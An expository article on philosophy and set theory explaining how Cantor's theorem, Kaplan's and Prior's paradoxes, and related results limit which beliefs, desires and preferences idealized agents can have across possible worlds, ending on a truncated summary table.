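# Cardinality limits on the beliefs and preferences of idealized agents

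## Possible worlds, attitudes and Cantor's theorem

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often reason about idealized agents, who have unlimited memory and attention, beliefs that never contradict one another and preferences that never run in a circle. Many of their theories describe these agents using possible worlds, the complete ways things could be. A cardinality limit is a result about how many things of some kind there can be. The limits on idealized agents arise because any collection of worlds has more subsets than members. If every subset is something an agent might think, and every state of the agent's mind belongs to some world, then there are too few worlds for each possible thought to have its own state of mind.

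How much this matters depends on what the theory is meant to do. An agent can have an opinion about every set of worlds at once, but it cannot be true that for each set there is a possible world where the agent has only that set in mind.

### Worlds and propositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with the example of Anne working at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one in her house, which is part of a larger one in her neighbourhood, and so on. The situation that contains all the others is the actual world. History could have gone differently in countless ways, and each complete way is another possible world. The phrase is at least as old as Leibniz, but philosophers made little use of it until the 1960s, when logicians used possible worlds to give a precise account of necessity. A sentence is necessarily true if it is true in every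 world, and possibly true if it is true in at least one.

We can also use possible worlds to define a proposition, which is what a sentence states and a person believes or doubts. A proposition is a function that returns "true" or "false" for each world. The set of worlds where it returns "true" carries the same information, so we can treat the proposition as that set. For example, the proposition that some swans are black is the set of worlds with black swans. One proposition implies another when the first set is a subset of the second.

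Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, used "proposition" to mean "a set of possible worlds, a region of logical space". To believe a proposition is to locate oneself in that region. His main reason for giving belief and desire the same kind of object was that attitudes cause behaviour in combination, and a theory of how they combine has to mention the logical relations among their objects. He also argued that some beliefs, such as beliefs about who or where one is, need finer objects than sets of worlds, and he proposed sets of possible individuals instead. There are at least as many of these as there are sets of worlds, so using them does not remedy a shortage of worlds.

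This simple account treats 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 as one proposition, because both equations hold at every possible world. An agent who believes one therefore believes the other, which is not true of people. Lewis set the problem aside and invited readers to suppose, if they wished, that he was discussing "imaginary hyper-rational creatures". The cardinality limits concern how many states of mind these creatures could have.

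### Credences and utilities

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains credences through the eclipse observations of 1919, which tested whether the Sun bends starlight, as Einstein's general relativity entails. That leaves three possibilities:

- *a*: the theory is true and the light bends
- *b*: the theory is false and the light bends anyway
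- *c*: the theory is false and the light does not bend

Suppose an astronomer gives these credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Her credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in the possibilities it contains, so her credence that the light bends, the set {*a*, *b*}, is 0.5. Three numbers fix her credence in all eight subsets, from the empty set at 0 to the full set at 1. A credence function is an assignment of this kind: the weights are never negative, they sum to 1, and they add up across sets that do not overlap. When she learns that the light did bend, she drops *c* to zero and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.4 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*. Her confidence in general relativity has doubled. (With infinitely many worlds, the weights of single worlds may no longer be enough to fix everything, and the rules of probability then apply to sets directly.)

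The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preferences similarly, starting from an agent who can compare any two options and whose preferences never run in a circle. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to make the distances between these numbers meaningful. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 3/4. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent the same preferences equally well, so anyone who counts states of preference must count the two sets of numbers as one state. The orthodox rule tells the agent to choose the option with the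 highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

One argument for holding ideal agents to these standards is that departing from them costs money. A person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will, if she bets by her credences, pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She spends $105 and collects $100 whether or not the claim is true. Someone with cyclic preferences will likewise pay for a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with and less money. Some philosophers prefer an argument from accuracy, which is that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth however things turn out.

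Logicians, economists and AI theorists adopted the model for different reasons. Logicians wanted a semantics for "knows" and "believes" as exact as the one for "necessarily". *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, uses a set of worlds, an assignment of truth values to basic statements at each world, and a relation for each agent that links a world to those the agent considers possible there. Economists wanted to know what people must believe for a prediction about their behaviour to hold. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger 1995) proves that if two players both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what each expects of the other, then those expectations form a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other. In artificial intelligence, *Semantics,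 possible worlds* (Perry 1998) traces new applications of logic to possible-worlds semantics. A credence function and a utility function also let a theorist specify what a machine ought to believe and choose before anyone knows how to compute it.

### Cantor's theorem

Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that any rule *f* matching each member *w* of a set *W* with a subset *f*(*w*) of *W* leaves at least one subset of *W* unmatched. For example, *W* could be the set of the three possibilities above, with *a*, *b* and *c* now standing for complete worlds.

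| World | Set matched with it | Is the world in its own set? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*a*, *b*} | yes |
| *b* | {*c*} | no |
| *c* | {*c*} | yes |

The diagonal set contains exactly the worlds that are not members of their own sets. Here it is {*b*}. This set cannot appear in the middle column, because it differs from the set beside *a* in whether it contains *a*, from the set beside *b* in whether it contains *b*, and likewise for *c*.

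For the general proof, let *D* be the set of all *w* in *W* such that *w* is not in *f*(*w*), and suppose that some world *d* has *D* as its set, so that *f*(*d*) = *D*. If *d* is in *D*, then by the definition of *D* it is not in *f*(*d*), which is *D*. If *d* is not in *D*, then it is not in *f*(*d*), so by the same definition it is in *D*. Both cases are contradictory, so no world has *D* as its set.

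Three worlds have eight subsets, which one can check by counting, but the argument also applies to infinite sets because it never assumes that *W* is finite. Two sets have the same cardinality if one can pair off their members with nothing left over on either side. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, because each *n* pairs with 2*n*. A set is countable if it is finite or if one can list its members in a sequence. The fractions are countable, and so are all the programs that anyone could write in a given programming language. The sets of whole numbers are not countable, because by Cantor's theorem any list of them leaves at least one out. There are as many of these sets as there are real numbers. In general, if *W* has *κ* members, it has 2^*κ* subsets, and the theorem states that *κ* < 2^*κ*.

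Removing a few members from an infinite set also doesn't change its size, and even removing infinitely many may not. For example, as many whole numbers remain after all the odd ones are removed. So excluding the empty set, or a few awkward propositions, cannot close the gap between the number of worlds and the number of sets of worlds.

### Three claims about what an agent can think

Cantor's theorem does not rule out an agent with an attitude to every proposition, because it does not limit how many inputs a single function can have. For example, a credence function can assign 1 to every set of worlds that contains a particular world *c* and 0 to every set that does not. This function satisfies all the rules of probability and covers every set of worlds, whether there are three worlds or uncountably many. An agent with this function even has a credence in the diagonal set {*b*}, namely 0.

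The theorem does refute a different claim, that for every set of worlds there is a world where that set is the agent's only thought, or her strongest belief. An ideal agent never has just one belief, because if she believes that it is raining, she also believes that it is raining or snowing. But she does have a strongest belief, from which all her others follow. Brandenburger and Keisler call this her assumption in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*. In their models, a player believes any set that includes all the states she considers possible, but she assumes only the set of exactly those states. Each state of the player therefore has exactly one assumed set, so assumption is a matching of the kind that Cantor's theorem covers.

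On this reading of the table, the agent in *a* correctly assumes that the light bends, the agent in *b* wrongly assumes that it does not, and the agent in *c* correctly assumes that it does not. The diagonal set is then the proposition that the agent's strongest belief is false. It is true at *b*, but the agent does not assume it at any world in the model. Brandenburger and Keisler prove the corresponding result for two players, Ann and Bob, whose beliefs are about each other. One of them, say Ann, has no more states than the other. Bob has at least two states, so the non-empty sets of his states outnumber his states, and therefore also outnumber Ann's states. There is therefore at least one such set that Ann never assumes. Brandenburger and Keisler leave out the empty set because in their models a player always considers something possible.

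*Limits of Logic #3*, by krishang, works through the version about an only thought, which is an exercise in Jeffrey Sanford Russell's textbook *The Limits of Logic*. Say that a world singles out a proposition if that proposition is the only one anyone believes there. Match each such world with the set of worlds where the singled-out proposition is true, and match every other world with the empty set. By Cantor's theorem, some set of worlds is not matched with any world, so no world singles out a proposition true at exactly the worlds in that set. The argument assumes only that for every set of worlds there is a proposition true at exactly those worlds, not that propositions *are* sets of worlds. It contradicts a claim close to Kaplan's principle, which says that any proposition could be the sole object of a given agent's attitude at a given time.

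A third claim, about whole states of opinion or preference, is that for every credence function, or every utility function, there is a world where the agent has it. Whether this can be true depends on which functions are allowed. If credence functions must put all their weight on one world, there are exactly as many functions as worlds, and the claim is true if the agent in each world is certain that she is in that world. If there are only three worlds but she may divide her credence among them in any proportion, there are infinitely many credence functions, so the claim is false. If utility functions are unrestricted, the claim is false however many worlds there are. Each set of worlds has its own utility function, which assigns 1 to the worlds in the set and 0 to the rest, and by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of worlds than worlds.

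### When worlds include the agent's mind

None of these shortages would arise if worlds included no facts about the agent. Levin (2006) notes in *Knowledge and Equilibrium* that in standard decision theory a state describes only the contingencies relevant to a decision. A farmer deciding when to harvest may need just two states, rain and dry. Neither state includes the farmer's opinion about the weather, so the farmer can have any of the infinitely many credence functions on the two states without the model needing a separate state for each.

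Levin adds that in game theory a state is sometimes a complete description of the world, including the agent's own beliefs and behaviour. Beliefs are included because what Bob does depends on what he expects Ann to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. So a state in Aumann and Brandenburger's models fixes the players' actions, their payoffs, their beliefs about these things, their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999) also treat each state as a complete description, and they assign to each state the set of states that the individual considers possible there. This assignment is the rule *f* of Cantor's theorem. The theorem applies to agents when the worlds themselves determine what the agent thinks. Possible worlds in the philosopher's sense always do, because they leave nothing out.

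Adding worlds does not make room for every possible belief, because it also adds sets of worlds that could be believed. Suppose the farmer's strongest belief about the weather can be any of the three non-empty sets of weather states, namely rain, dry, or either. Combining these with the two kinds of weather gives six worlds, which are enough if the farmer has beliefs only about the weather. But six worlds have 63 non-empty subsets, most of them partly about what the farmer believes. Allowing each of those subsets to be the farmer's strongest belief in either kind of weather requires 126 worlds, which have about 8.5 × 10³⁷ non-empty subsets.

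## What Kaplan's and Prior's arguments prove

The philosopher David Kaplan turned the shortage of worlds into an objection to treating propositions as sets of worlds. His argument has three premises:

- Every set of worlds is a proposition, the one that is true at exactly those worlds.
- The possible worlds form a set.
- For every proposition, it is possible that a given agent at a given time has a given attitude to it and to nothing else.

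The last of these is Kaplan's principle. To see how the premises conflict, suppose the agent is Ann, the time is noon, and the attitude is wondering whether something is so. By Kaplan's principle, for each proposition *p* there is at least one world where Ann is wondering only about *p* at noon. Pick one such world for each proposition and call it *w*(*p*). If *p* and *q* are different propositions, then *w*(*p*) and *w*(*q*) are different worlds, because Ann cannot be wondering only about *p* and only about *q* at noon in the same world. So there are at least as many worlds as propositions. But every set of worlds is a proposition, and by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of worlds than worlds. So there are also more propositions than worlds, which is a contradiction.

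Lindström, in *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, points out that distinguishing propositions that are true at the same worlds does not help, because this can only increase the number of propositions. The premise that worlds form a set is included because Cantor's theorem, in its usual form, is about sets.

The words "and to nothing else" are essential. Without them, Kaplan's principle requires only that for every proposition there is some world where Ann has the attitude to it. One world where she wonders about everything would be enough, since *w*(*p*) could then be the same world for every *p*. The weaker principle also raises no cardinality problem for belief. If Ann is certain in each world that she is in that world, then for every proposition that is true in some world, there is a world where she believes it.

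According to Lindström, Kaplan allowed that his principle might be false, since there might be deep metaphysical reasons why a given thinker cannot entertain some propositions. But he objected that logic alone should not settle the matter. A logic of "possibly" and "Ann is wondering whether" is supposed to leave open what Ann can wonder about, and possible-worlds semantics does not. This objection has some extra force for idealized agents, because the idealization removes the usual reasons for thinking that a proposition might be beyond someone, such as a short memory or a lack of concepts. David Lewis replied that Kaplan's principle is false, since most sets of worlds are not possible contents of thought.

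Bertrand Russell found a related contradiction in 1903. For any class of propositions, there is a proposition that every member of the class is true. If different classes always give different propositions, there are at least as many propositions as classes of propositions, which Cantor's theorem rules out. According to Lindström, John Myhill used the same reasoning in 1958 to show that one of Alonzo Church's logics of meaning was inconsistent. Possible-worlds semantics seemed safe from this contradiction because it does not give each class its own proposition. Three worlds, for example, yield eight propositions and 256 classes of propositions, but the proposition that every member of a class is true is always one of those eight. Kaplan's argument showed that the theory had a separate problem. He circulated the argument from the mid-1970s and presented it in lectures at Oxford in 1980. Martin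 Davies discussed it in *Meaning, Quantification, Necessity* (1981), but Kaplan did not publish his own paper on it until 1995.

### Prior's theorem

By then Arthur Prior had already proved something that conflicts with Kaplan's principle and involves no counting. His paper *On a Family of Paradoxes* (1961), which the anthology *Reflexivity* (Bartlett 1992) reprints, starts from the story of Epimenides, a Cretan who says that nothing said by a Cretan is true. The version for a single thinker concerns the proposition that everything the agent is now thinking is false, or Prior's proposition for short. The theorem is that anyone who thinks it must also be thinking something true and something false. The proof is as follows:

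1. Suppose Ann is thinking that everything she is now thinking is false.
2. If this were true, Ann would be thinking something true, so not everything she is thinking would be false. So it is not true.
3. Ann is therefore thinking something false, namely Prior's proposition.
4. Since it is false that everything she is thinking is false, she is also thinking something true.

The true thought cannot be Prior's proposition, which is false, so Ann has at least two thoughts. In symbols, with *Qp* for "Ann is thinking that *p*", the theorem is

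*Q*∀*p*(*Qp* → ¬*p*) → [∃*p*(*Qp* ∧ *p*) ∧ ∃*p*(*Qp* ∧ ¬*p*)].

Prior's proposition therefore cannot be the only thing Ann is thinking, and Kaplan's principle is false for at least one proposition. Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016), in *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox*, observe that the proof requires only the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if", plus the rule that whatever holds of every proposition holds of any particular one. Step 2 uses this rule to apply "everything she is now thinking is false" to Prior's proposition. No step involves worlds, sets or sizes. Uzquiano (2018), in the talk *Cantorian Counterexamples and the Limits of Thought*, pointed out that philosophers usually introduce Kaplan's paradox as a consequence of Cantor's theorem, even though the negation of Kaplan's principle is provable in a simple logic where cardinality plays no role.

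The two arguments are still closely related. If Ann has exactly one thought in each world, Prior's proposition is the diagonal set for the matching of worlds with her thoughts. The counting argument also shows how common the exceptions are. If there are infinitely many worlds, say *κ*, there are at least 2^*κ* propositions, but at most *κ* of them can be Ann's only thought, so almost all are exceptions. The counting argument does not identify any of these exceptions, but Prior's theorem provides one under the much weaker assumption that the sentence "everything Ann is now thinking is false" expresses a proposition. For this reason Lindström doubts that denying that every set of worlds is a proposition would solve Kaplan's problem.

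### Which attitudes the theorem covers

Williamson notes in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano* that the letter *Q* can stand for any phrase that turns one statement into another, such as "Ann hopes that" or "a Cretan says that". Prior's friend Peter Geach suggested fear as an example. If someone fears that none of his fears is true, he must have at least one other fear, and that one must be true.

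For belief, the theorem is that anyone who believes that all her beliefs are false also has a true belief. An ideal agent always has a true belief, because she believes every logical truth. But if we read *Qp* as "Ann's strongest belief is that *p*", the theorem implies that if Ann's strongest belief were that her strongest belief is false, she would have two strongest beliefs. Since she can't have two, this is another proof of the earlier result that her strongest belief is never that her strongest belief is false.

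Losing this one set of worlds may not matter much. If Ann always knows what her strongest belief is, then in every world she considers possible she has the same strongest belief, and it is true there. She is therefore certain that it is true, and she would never have believed the opposite. The limit matters more because, by the counting argument, nearly every other set of worlds is missing too, whether or not believing it is self-defeating.

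The theorem also blocks some sensible thoughts. In one of Prior's examples, Mr X considers Mr Y a complete idiot. At six o'clock, Mr X believes that he is in Room 8 and Mr Y is in Room 7, but in fact Mr X is alone in Room 7 and Mr Y is in Room 6. Mr X thinks that nothing anyone in Room 7 is thinking at six is true. By the theorem, he cannot think this unless someone in Room 7 is also thinking something true. He could have thought it if his room had been numbered 9, so what he can think appears to depend on his room's number.

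Prior considered saying that Mr X is really thinking about Room 6, where Mr Y is. But if Mr X had been in Room 9, we would say that he was thinking about Room 7 and was mistaken about who was in it, even though his state of mind would have been the same. Prior found no better description and concluded, "very unwillingly", that thoughts and fears relate us to the real world, and that the world must sometimes prevent us from having them. Idealization does not help, because an agent can reason perfectly and still not know which room she is in.

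Prior could explain some cases by distinguishing words from what they express. Suppose the only sentence Kaplan writes on a whiteboard at midnight is "everything Kaplan writes on a whiteboard at midnight is false". Prior would answer that Kaplan has written a sentence but has not thereby written *that* anything is so. Bacon and colleagues argue that this fails when *Qp* means "Kaplan *seems* to have said that *p*". Prior would then have to deny that Kaplan even seems to have said the thing in question, or else find something further that he seems to have said. They consider this odd, so they explore a logic in which the rule used in step 2 does not always hold.

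### Paradoxes of desire

A desire is satisfied if what the agent wants is so, just as a belief is true if what the agent believes is so. The theorem therefore carries over to desires. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) uses Chris Heathwood's case of an agent whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. If this desire is satisfied, he has a satisfied desire, so what he wants is not so and the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, then since it is his only desire, none of his desires is satisfied, which is what he wants, so it is satisfied. Both cases are contradictory, so there can be no such agent.

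Suppose he also desires a cup of coffee. If he gets it, there is no contradiction, because one of his desires is satisfied and the other is frustrated. If he does not get it, the contradiction returns. So he can have both desires only if he gets the coffee.

Skow thinks it is easy to deny that anyone has Heathwood's desire. On one account of desire, which he takes roughly from Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that one believes will bring it about. A desire of this kind divides the possible worlds into those the agent wants and those he does not, and a desire for its own frustration gives no consistent way to divide them. Someone might still sincerely say he has this desire, perhaps because he paid a hypnotist to implant it. But Skow holds that some other desire will always fit what the person does. For example, he may want to frustrate all of his *first-order*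 desires, the ones that are not themselves about his desires or his welfare.

Skow is less willing to deny that people can want to be badly off, and this desire leads to a paradox for the theory that a person's welfare consists in having their desires satisfied. In his example, a man's other desires contribute −6 to his welfare, and he also wants, with intensity 10, to have negative welfare. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is positive, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, so it is satisfied.

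Skow's solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Suppose that welfare can range from −20 to 20, and that the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −*W*/20 when the man's welfare is *W*. His welfare then has to satisfy the equation

*W* = −6 + 10 × (−*W*/20),

which gives *W* = −4. The desire is satisfied to degree 0.2 and raises his welfare from −6 to −4. The straight-line rule is only the simplest choice. Any rule on which satisfaction falls continuously as welfare rises also has a consistent solution, because one side of the equation rises while the other falls, and they must meet somewhere. On the same approach, the desire that none of one's desires be satisfied is satisfied to degree zero if it is the agent's only desire.

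Appealing to degrees of satisfaction does not get around Prior's theorem. Skow concedes that on his theory nobody can have a desire to be badly off that is fully satisfied whenever welfare is negative and not satisfied at all otherwise. But if the object of a desire is a set of worlds, every desire has a sharp cut-off like this, because every world is either in the set or outside it. Degrees of satisfaction help those who think that desires have some other structure.

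In *Paradoxical Desires*, Jerzak (2018) argues that it is a mistake to deny that such desires are possible. In his example, Mal's strongest desire is that Ben's strongest desire not be satisfied, and Ben's strongest desire is that Mal's be satisfied. So Mal's desire is satisfied if and only if Ben's is not, and Ben's is satisfied if and only if Mal's is. It follows that Ben's desire is satisfied if and only if it is not.

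Each desire is unremarkable on its own. Mal would get what she wants if Ben most wanted a beer and did not get one. Her behaviour could also give us good reason to say she has the desire. She knocks away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications, and if he wanted something else, she would try to prevent that instead. If Ben wants ice cream, saying only that Mal wants him not to have ice cream would miss this pattern.

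The remaining way to deny the case is to say that Mal and Ben cannot have their desires at the same time. Jerzak imagines that Ben at first most wants a woman called Monika to get a job, then forgets about her, thinks warmly of Mal, and comes to want above all that Mal get what she most wants. If the combination is impossible, either Ben's new desire takes away Mal's without changing anything in her, or something stops Ben from forming an ordinary, kind wish. Jerzak accepts that what a person thinks can depend on her surroundings. Someone who has only been in contact with H₂O cannot have the same thoughts about water as someone on a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes. But there the person's causal history explains the difference, and he finds nothing to explain a difference in Mal's case except the need to avoid a contradiction. He concludes that Mal and Ben can have these desires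 at the same time and that it is indeterminate whether either desire is satisfied. He therefore gives up the classical rule that a supposition must be false if it leads to a contradiction.

Jerzak is right that the impossibility is surprising, but surprise is weak evidence against a proof this short. Someone who keeps classical logic can agree with everything he says about how Mal behaves, and deny only that "she wants Ben's strongest desire to be frustrated" is the correct account of that behavior in a world where Ben's strongest desire is about hers. They then need another account of what she wants there. Skow says the right substitute depends on the details of each case, and he has no general rule for finding it.

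### Groups of thoughts and Mirimanoff's paradox

In his talk, Uzquiano suggested a way to look for more results like Prior's. Given any function from a set to its subsets, a mathematician can define a subset that the function misses, and different definitions may lead to different limits on thought. *Some Results on the Limits of Thought* (2018), by Andrew Bacon and Uzquiano, extends Prior's theorem in two directions.

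Prior's argument extends to finite groups of propositions where nobody can think all of them and nothing else. Suppose Ann is thinking that everything she is now thinking is false, and also that everything she is now thinking is false *and* it is raining. The first thought is Prior's proposition, which is false, as before. The second thought implies the first, so it is false too. If these are her only thoughts, then everything she is thinking is false, which makes Prior's proposition true, a contradiction. The same reasoning applies if she has any number of further thoughts, as long as each of them implies Prior's proposition.

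Sometimes Ann can't have certain thoughts together even though she could have each on its own. Prior discusses a puzzle from the medieval logician Jean Buridan in which two people state truths, a third states a falsehood, and a fourth says that the four of them are telling exactly as many truths as falsehoods. Ann would face the same difficulty with only two thoughts, a logical truth and the thought that exactly as many of her thoughts are true as false. If the second thought is true, she has two true thoughts and no false ones, so it is false. If it is false, she has one of each, so it is true. But if it were her only thought, it would be false, since she would have one false thought and no true ones.

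Bacon and Uzquiano's other extension uses a paradox about sets that Dmitry Mirimanoff published in 1917. A set is well-founded if every path from it to one of its members, then to a member of that member, and so on, comes to an end. If there were a set of all well-founded sets, every path from it would come to an end, because the first step would always lead to a well-founded set. So it would be well-founded, and therefore a member of itself. But then one could move from it to itself forever, so there is no such set.

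To turn this into a result about thoughts, say that we can move from one world to another if and only if Ann has exactly one thought in the first world and that thought is true in the second. Call a world grounded if every path of moves from it ends. The proposition that Ann is in a grounded world cannot be her only thought at any world. Suppose it were her only thought at some world *w*. Every move from *w* would then lead to a grounded world, so *w* would be grounded too. But then her thought would be true at *w*, so we could move from *w* to *w* forever, and *w* would not be grounded.

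A two-world model shows that this is not Prior's proposition in another form. Suppose that in each world Ann's only thought is that she is in the other one.

| World | Ann's only thought | Is everything she is thinking false? | Is the world grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*b*} | yes | no |
| *b* | {*a*} | yes | no |

Prior's proposition is true at both worlds, because Ann is wrong at both. The proposition that her world is grounded is true at neither, because we can go back and forth between *a* and *b* without end. This model has four sets of worlds. Ann thinks {*a*} and {*b*}, but not {*a*, *b*} or the empty set, which are the two that the proofs rule out.

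Mirimanoff's version restricts wondering and supposing more than it restricts ideal belief. An ideal agent always has a strongest belief, and that belief is true at some world. If we use strongest beliefs to define the moves, there is a move from every world, so no world is grounded. The blocked proposition is then the empty set, which a consistent agent would not believe anyway.

### Who can think the blocked proposition

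Prior stressed that he had not shown that nobody, or even that no Cretan, can say that nothing said by a Cretan is true. If some other Cretan has said something true, Epimenides can say that nothing said by a Cretan is true, and he is wrong. A non-Cretan can say it whatever the Cretans have said. Prior welcomed this, because a logic that stopped Cretans from ever saying it would put them "at an excessive disadvantage beside the rest of mankind".

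Similarly, Bob can think that everything Ann is thinking at noon is false, even if he is thinking nothing else, and he may well be right. Ann can think it herself at one o'clock. In the three-world model where Ann's strongest belief is never {*b*}, Bob's can be {*b*} in all three worlds. Ann can also give {*b*} a credence and take it into account when she decides what to do. In the two-world model, if we take the thoughts in the table to be strongest beliefs, she even believes the blocked proposition {*a*, *b*}, though not as her strongest belief, because her strongest belief in each world implies it.

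So for each agent and time, some proposition cannot be that agent's only thought at that time, but it need not be the same proposition for everyone. A group of agents can sometimes cover all the propositions between them. If there are three worlds, for example, there are eight sets of worlds, and three agents at a single moment have nine opportunities to think just one thing, one for each agent in each world. If there are infinitely many worlds, no group can cover all the propositions unless there are more agents or more moments than worlds. Otherwise, there are no more combinations of a world, an agent and a moment than there are worlds, and each combination provides at most one sole thought. If every set of worlds is a proposition, then by Cantor's theorem some propositions are not the only thought of any agent, at any time, in any world.

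## How many belief states and preference states fit in a set of worlds

At a given time, Ann has exactly one belief state and one preference state in each world. So if there are *κ* worlds, she has at most *κ* belief states and *κ* preference states across them. A family of states is small enough to fit in the worlds if it has at most *κ* members. Kaplan and Prior were concerned with single thoughts, but a Bayesian agent has a whole credence function and utility function. Some families of these functions have far more members than there are sets of worlds, while others have exactly *κ*.

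### Ranking a few worlds

Preferences are easiest to count when there are only a few worlds. Suppose Ann can compare any two worlds, may be indifferent between them, and never prefers in a circle. Such a ranking is called a weak order. Three worlds have 13 weak orders: six without ties, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last place, and one where all three tie. OEIS's *Fubini numbers*, a page in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the counts for one world, two worlds and so on as 1, 3, 13, 75, 541. Rankings therefore outnumber worlds starting at two worlds, which have three rankings, and four worlds have 75.

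### Infinitely many worlds

Let ℵ₀ ("aleph-zero") be the number of whole numbers, so that 2^ℵ₀ is the number of real numbers. Most of the counting uses two rules from *The Axiom of Choice and Cardinal Arithmetic*, a textbook chapter on set theory. The first is that the product of two infinite numbers is the larger of the two. The second is that the number of functions from a set with *λ* members to a set with *μ* members, written *μ*^*λ*, is 2^*λ* if *λ* is infinite and *μ* is anywhere from 2 to 2^*λ*.

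A utility function assigns a real number to each of *κ* worlds, so by the second rule there are 2^*κ* utility functions, as many as there are sets of worlds. The number is the same if functions that differ only by rescaling are counted as one. As before, each set of worlds has a utility function that assigns 1 inside the set and 0 outside it. These functions all express different preferences, except that those for the empty set and the full set both express complete indifference. There are therefore at least 2^*κ* preference orders. There are also at most 2^*κ*, because a preference order is a set of pairs of worlds (those where the first is at least as good as the second), and *κ* worlds form only *κ* × *κ* = *κ* pairs.

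Credence functions can be more numerous because they assign numbers to sets of worlds. How many there are depends on the addition rule. Finite additivity requires credences to add up across any finite number of sets that do not overlap, and countable additivity requires the same for infinite sequences of such sets. A fair lottery over all the whole numbers satisfies only finite additivity, since each ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win. If only finite additivity is required, there are at most 2^(2^*κ*) credence functions on all sets of worlds, because that is the number of ways to assign real numbers to 2^*κ* sets.

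The actual number equals this upper bound. *Filters, Ultrafilters and Boolean Algebras* gives Bedřich Pospíšil's proof. An ultrafilter represents a consistent set of opinions about every proposition. For each set of worlds, it contains either that set or its complement but not both, and it contains whatever any two of its members jointly imply. An agent who is certain of exactly the propositions in an ultrafilter has credence 1 or 0 in every proposition, and her credences are finitely additive. So it is enough to find 2^(2^*κ*) ultrafilters.

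Pospíšil's proof uses 2^*κ* propositions that are independent, meaning that any finite number of them can be true while any finite number of the others are false. When there are ℵ₀ worlds, we can construct these propositions by labelling each world with a finite sample of whole numbers and a finite list of finite sets. There are only ℵ₀ such labels, so each can have its own world. For each set *u* of whole numbers, consider the proposition that the members of *u* that are in the sample form a set on the list. Suppose a world has the sample {2, 3, 4} and its list contains only the set {2, 4}. The proposition for the even numbers is true, because the even numbers in the sample are 2 and 4. The proposition for the primes is false, because the primes in the sample are 2 and 3. Given any finite number of different sets, we can choose a sample large enough that no two of them have the same members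 in it. We can then make the proposition for each set true or false by putting its members in the sample on the list or leaving them off. The same construction works for larger *κ*.

Each of the 2^*κ* independent propositions can be answered "yes" or "no", which gives 2^(2^*κ*) ways to answer them all. For each way, any finite number of the answers are consistent with each other, so some ultrafilter contains every proposition answered "yes" and the complement of every proposition answered "no". Different ways of answering give different ultrafilters, so there are at least 2^(2^*κ*) ultrafilters.

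Nearly all of these ultrafilters describe an agent who has a definite answer to every question, yet is certain of each world that it is not the actual one. Proving that such ultrafilters exist requires the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without defining them.

### Families that fit

Suppose instead that Ann spreads her credence over a countable set of worlds, with weights that add up to 1. There are *κ*^ℵ₀ ways to choose the worlds, and the choice of weights does not increase this number, so there are *κ*^ℵ₀ such credence functions. If there are ℵ₀ worlds, there are 2^ℵ₀ functions, which is too many to fit. If there are 2^ℵ₀ worlds, there are (2^ℵ₀)^ℵ₀ = 2^ℵ₀ functions, which fit because there are as many worlds as functions. Each function still gives Ann a credence in every set of worlds.

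A larger number of worlds is not always better. If *κ* is the limit of the sequence ℵ₀, 2^ℵ₀, 2^(2^ℵ₀) and so on, then *κ*^ℵ₀ is again greater than *κ*.

Many theorists want credence functions that can also spread over a continuum, like the uniform distribution on an interval. They usually work with a Polish space, which has a suitable notion of distance, a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point, and no missing limits. Examples include the real line and the set of infinite sequences of coin flips, where two sequences are close if they agree for a long time before they differ. The credences apply only to the Borel sets, which are built from the simplest regions by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

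Suppose each world is an infinite sequence of coin flips, so there are 2^ℵ₀ worlds. By countable additivity, Ann's credences in the finite opening runs, such as heads-heads-tails, determine her credence in every Borel set. There are only ℵ₀ opening runs, so there are at most (2^ℵ₀)^ℵ₀ = 2^ℵ₀ credence functions. There are also at least that many, because she could be certain of any one sequence. The result holds for every Polish space with 2^ℵ₀ points. The Borel probabilities on a Polish space form a Polish space themselves (*Spaces of Measures*), and no Polish space has more than 2^ℵ₀ points (*Polish space*, on the mathematics wiki nLab).

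There are also only 2^ℵ₀ continuous utility functions. A utility function on the coin-flip worlds is continuous if flips far enough down the sequence make as little difference as one likes. Its values at the sequences that end in tails forever determine it, and there are only ℵ₀ of these sequences. The textbook chapter *Real Numbers* uses the same reasoning for functions on the real line. There are 2^(2^ℵ₀) such functions in total, but only 2^ℵ₀ continuous ones, because the values of a continuous function at the rational numbers determine it. With a continuous utility function, Ann can still prefer any one world to all others, for example by valuing worlds less the farther they are from it.

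| Family of states | Number of members, given *κ* worlds | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of worlds | 2^*κ* | no |
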